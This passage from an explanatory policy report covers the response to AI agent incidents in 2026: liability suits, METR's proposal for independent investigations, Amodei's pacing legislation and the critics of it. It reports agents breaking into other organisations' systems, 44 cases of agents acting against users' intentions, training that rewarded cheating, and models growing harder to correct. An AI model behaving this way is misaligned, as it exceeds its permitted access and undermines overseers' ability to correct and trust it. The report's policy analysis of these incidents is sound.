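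The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group is seeking a court order rather than money. The order would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, also favours product liability, which he prefers to government approval of models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

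The incidents suggest that liability alone would not be enough. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion, and a victim who doesn't know about a break-in can't sue. The threat of paying damages is also a weak deterrent if the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

### Independent investigation

Soon after the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed that AI companies log every such event and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that the investigators would need to run the models themselves, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They could then trace misconduct to its cause. For example, if one set of training tasks had rewarded cheating, the developer could remove those tasks and check whether the behaviour stopped. These investigations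 might settle some of the disagreement between security practitioners and alignment researchers.

*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), which METR presented on 30 September, covers the Hugging Face attack, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Senator Andy Kim worried that many more may never become public.

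METR could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI agreed. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Models are improving so fast that a company might replace the model under investigation before the report came out. Narrower first inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

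### Compulsory testing and slower development

If models are becoming harder to correct, researchers need more time as well as better security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adopted this argument in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

In November, Amodei (2026) followed with proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. He also wants it to limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and to let the government block risky training. He rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI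 first, and partly because he thinks companies can build it safely.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Rival chief executives had welcomed the September essay, but *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that the leading company shouldn't set the pace for everyone. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford tests and audits that might ruin a small competitor.

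Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill from Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his argument that the bill's threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training would eventually cover many startups. A fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, but lawmakers could raise it over time. His objection concerns which companies the law should cover, not whether outside testing is useful.

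The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against the October draft than against the November essay. The draft would have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). In November, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to keep competitors out would have little reason to ask for stricter state laws or continued exposure to lawsuits.

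In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, another critic, Mowshowitz (2026), supports much of the legislation but calls Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also argues that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence leads others to race too.

Senator Joni Ernst raised another objection at the September hearing: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Her colleague Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue agents operate freely. He may well be right, but a government can strictly control its agents and still develop stronger ones as fast as possible. Amodei would combine a slower pace with limits on exports to China and safety talks with Beijing.

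### The law in December 2026

Most of these remedies were still proposals in early December 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish their safety frameworks and system cards, which describe how they tested a model. Compulsory outside testing would go further than these disclosure rules. A White House accord encourages companies to admit evaluators. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it has not become law.

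The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that this made strong federal legislation much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature.

In Europe, strict product liability rules take effect on 9 December, almost a year before the AI Act's requirement for human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems. In the United States, if an agent broke into a company's systems, the company would for now have to rely mainly on the older laws that Ohm described.
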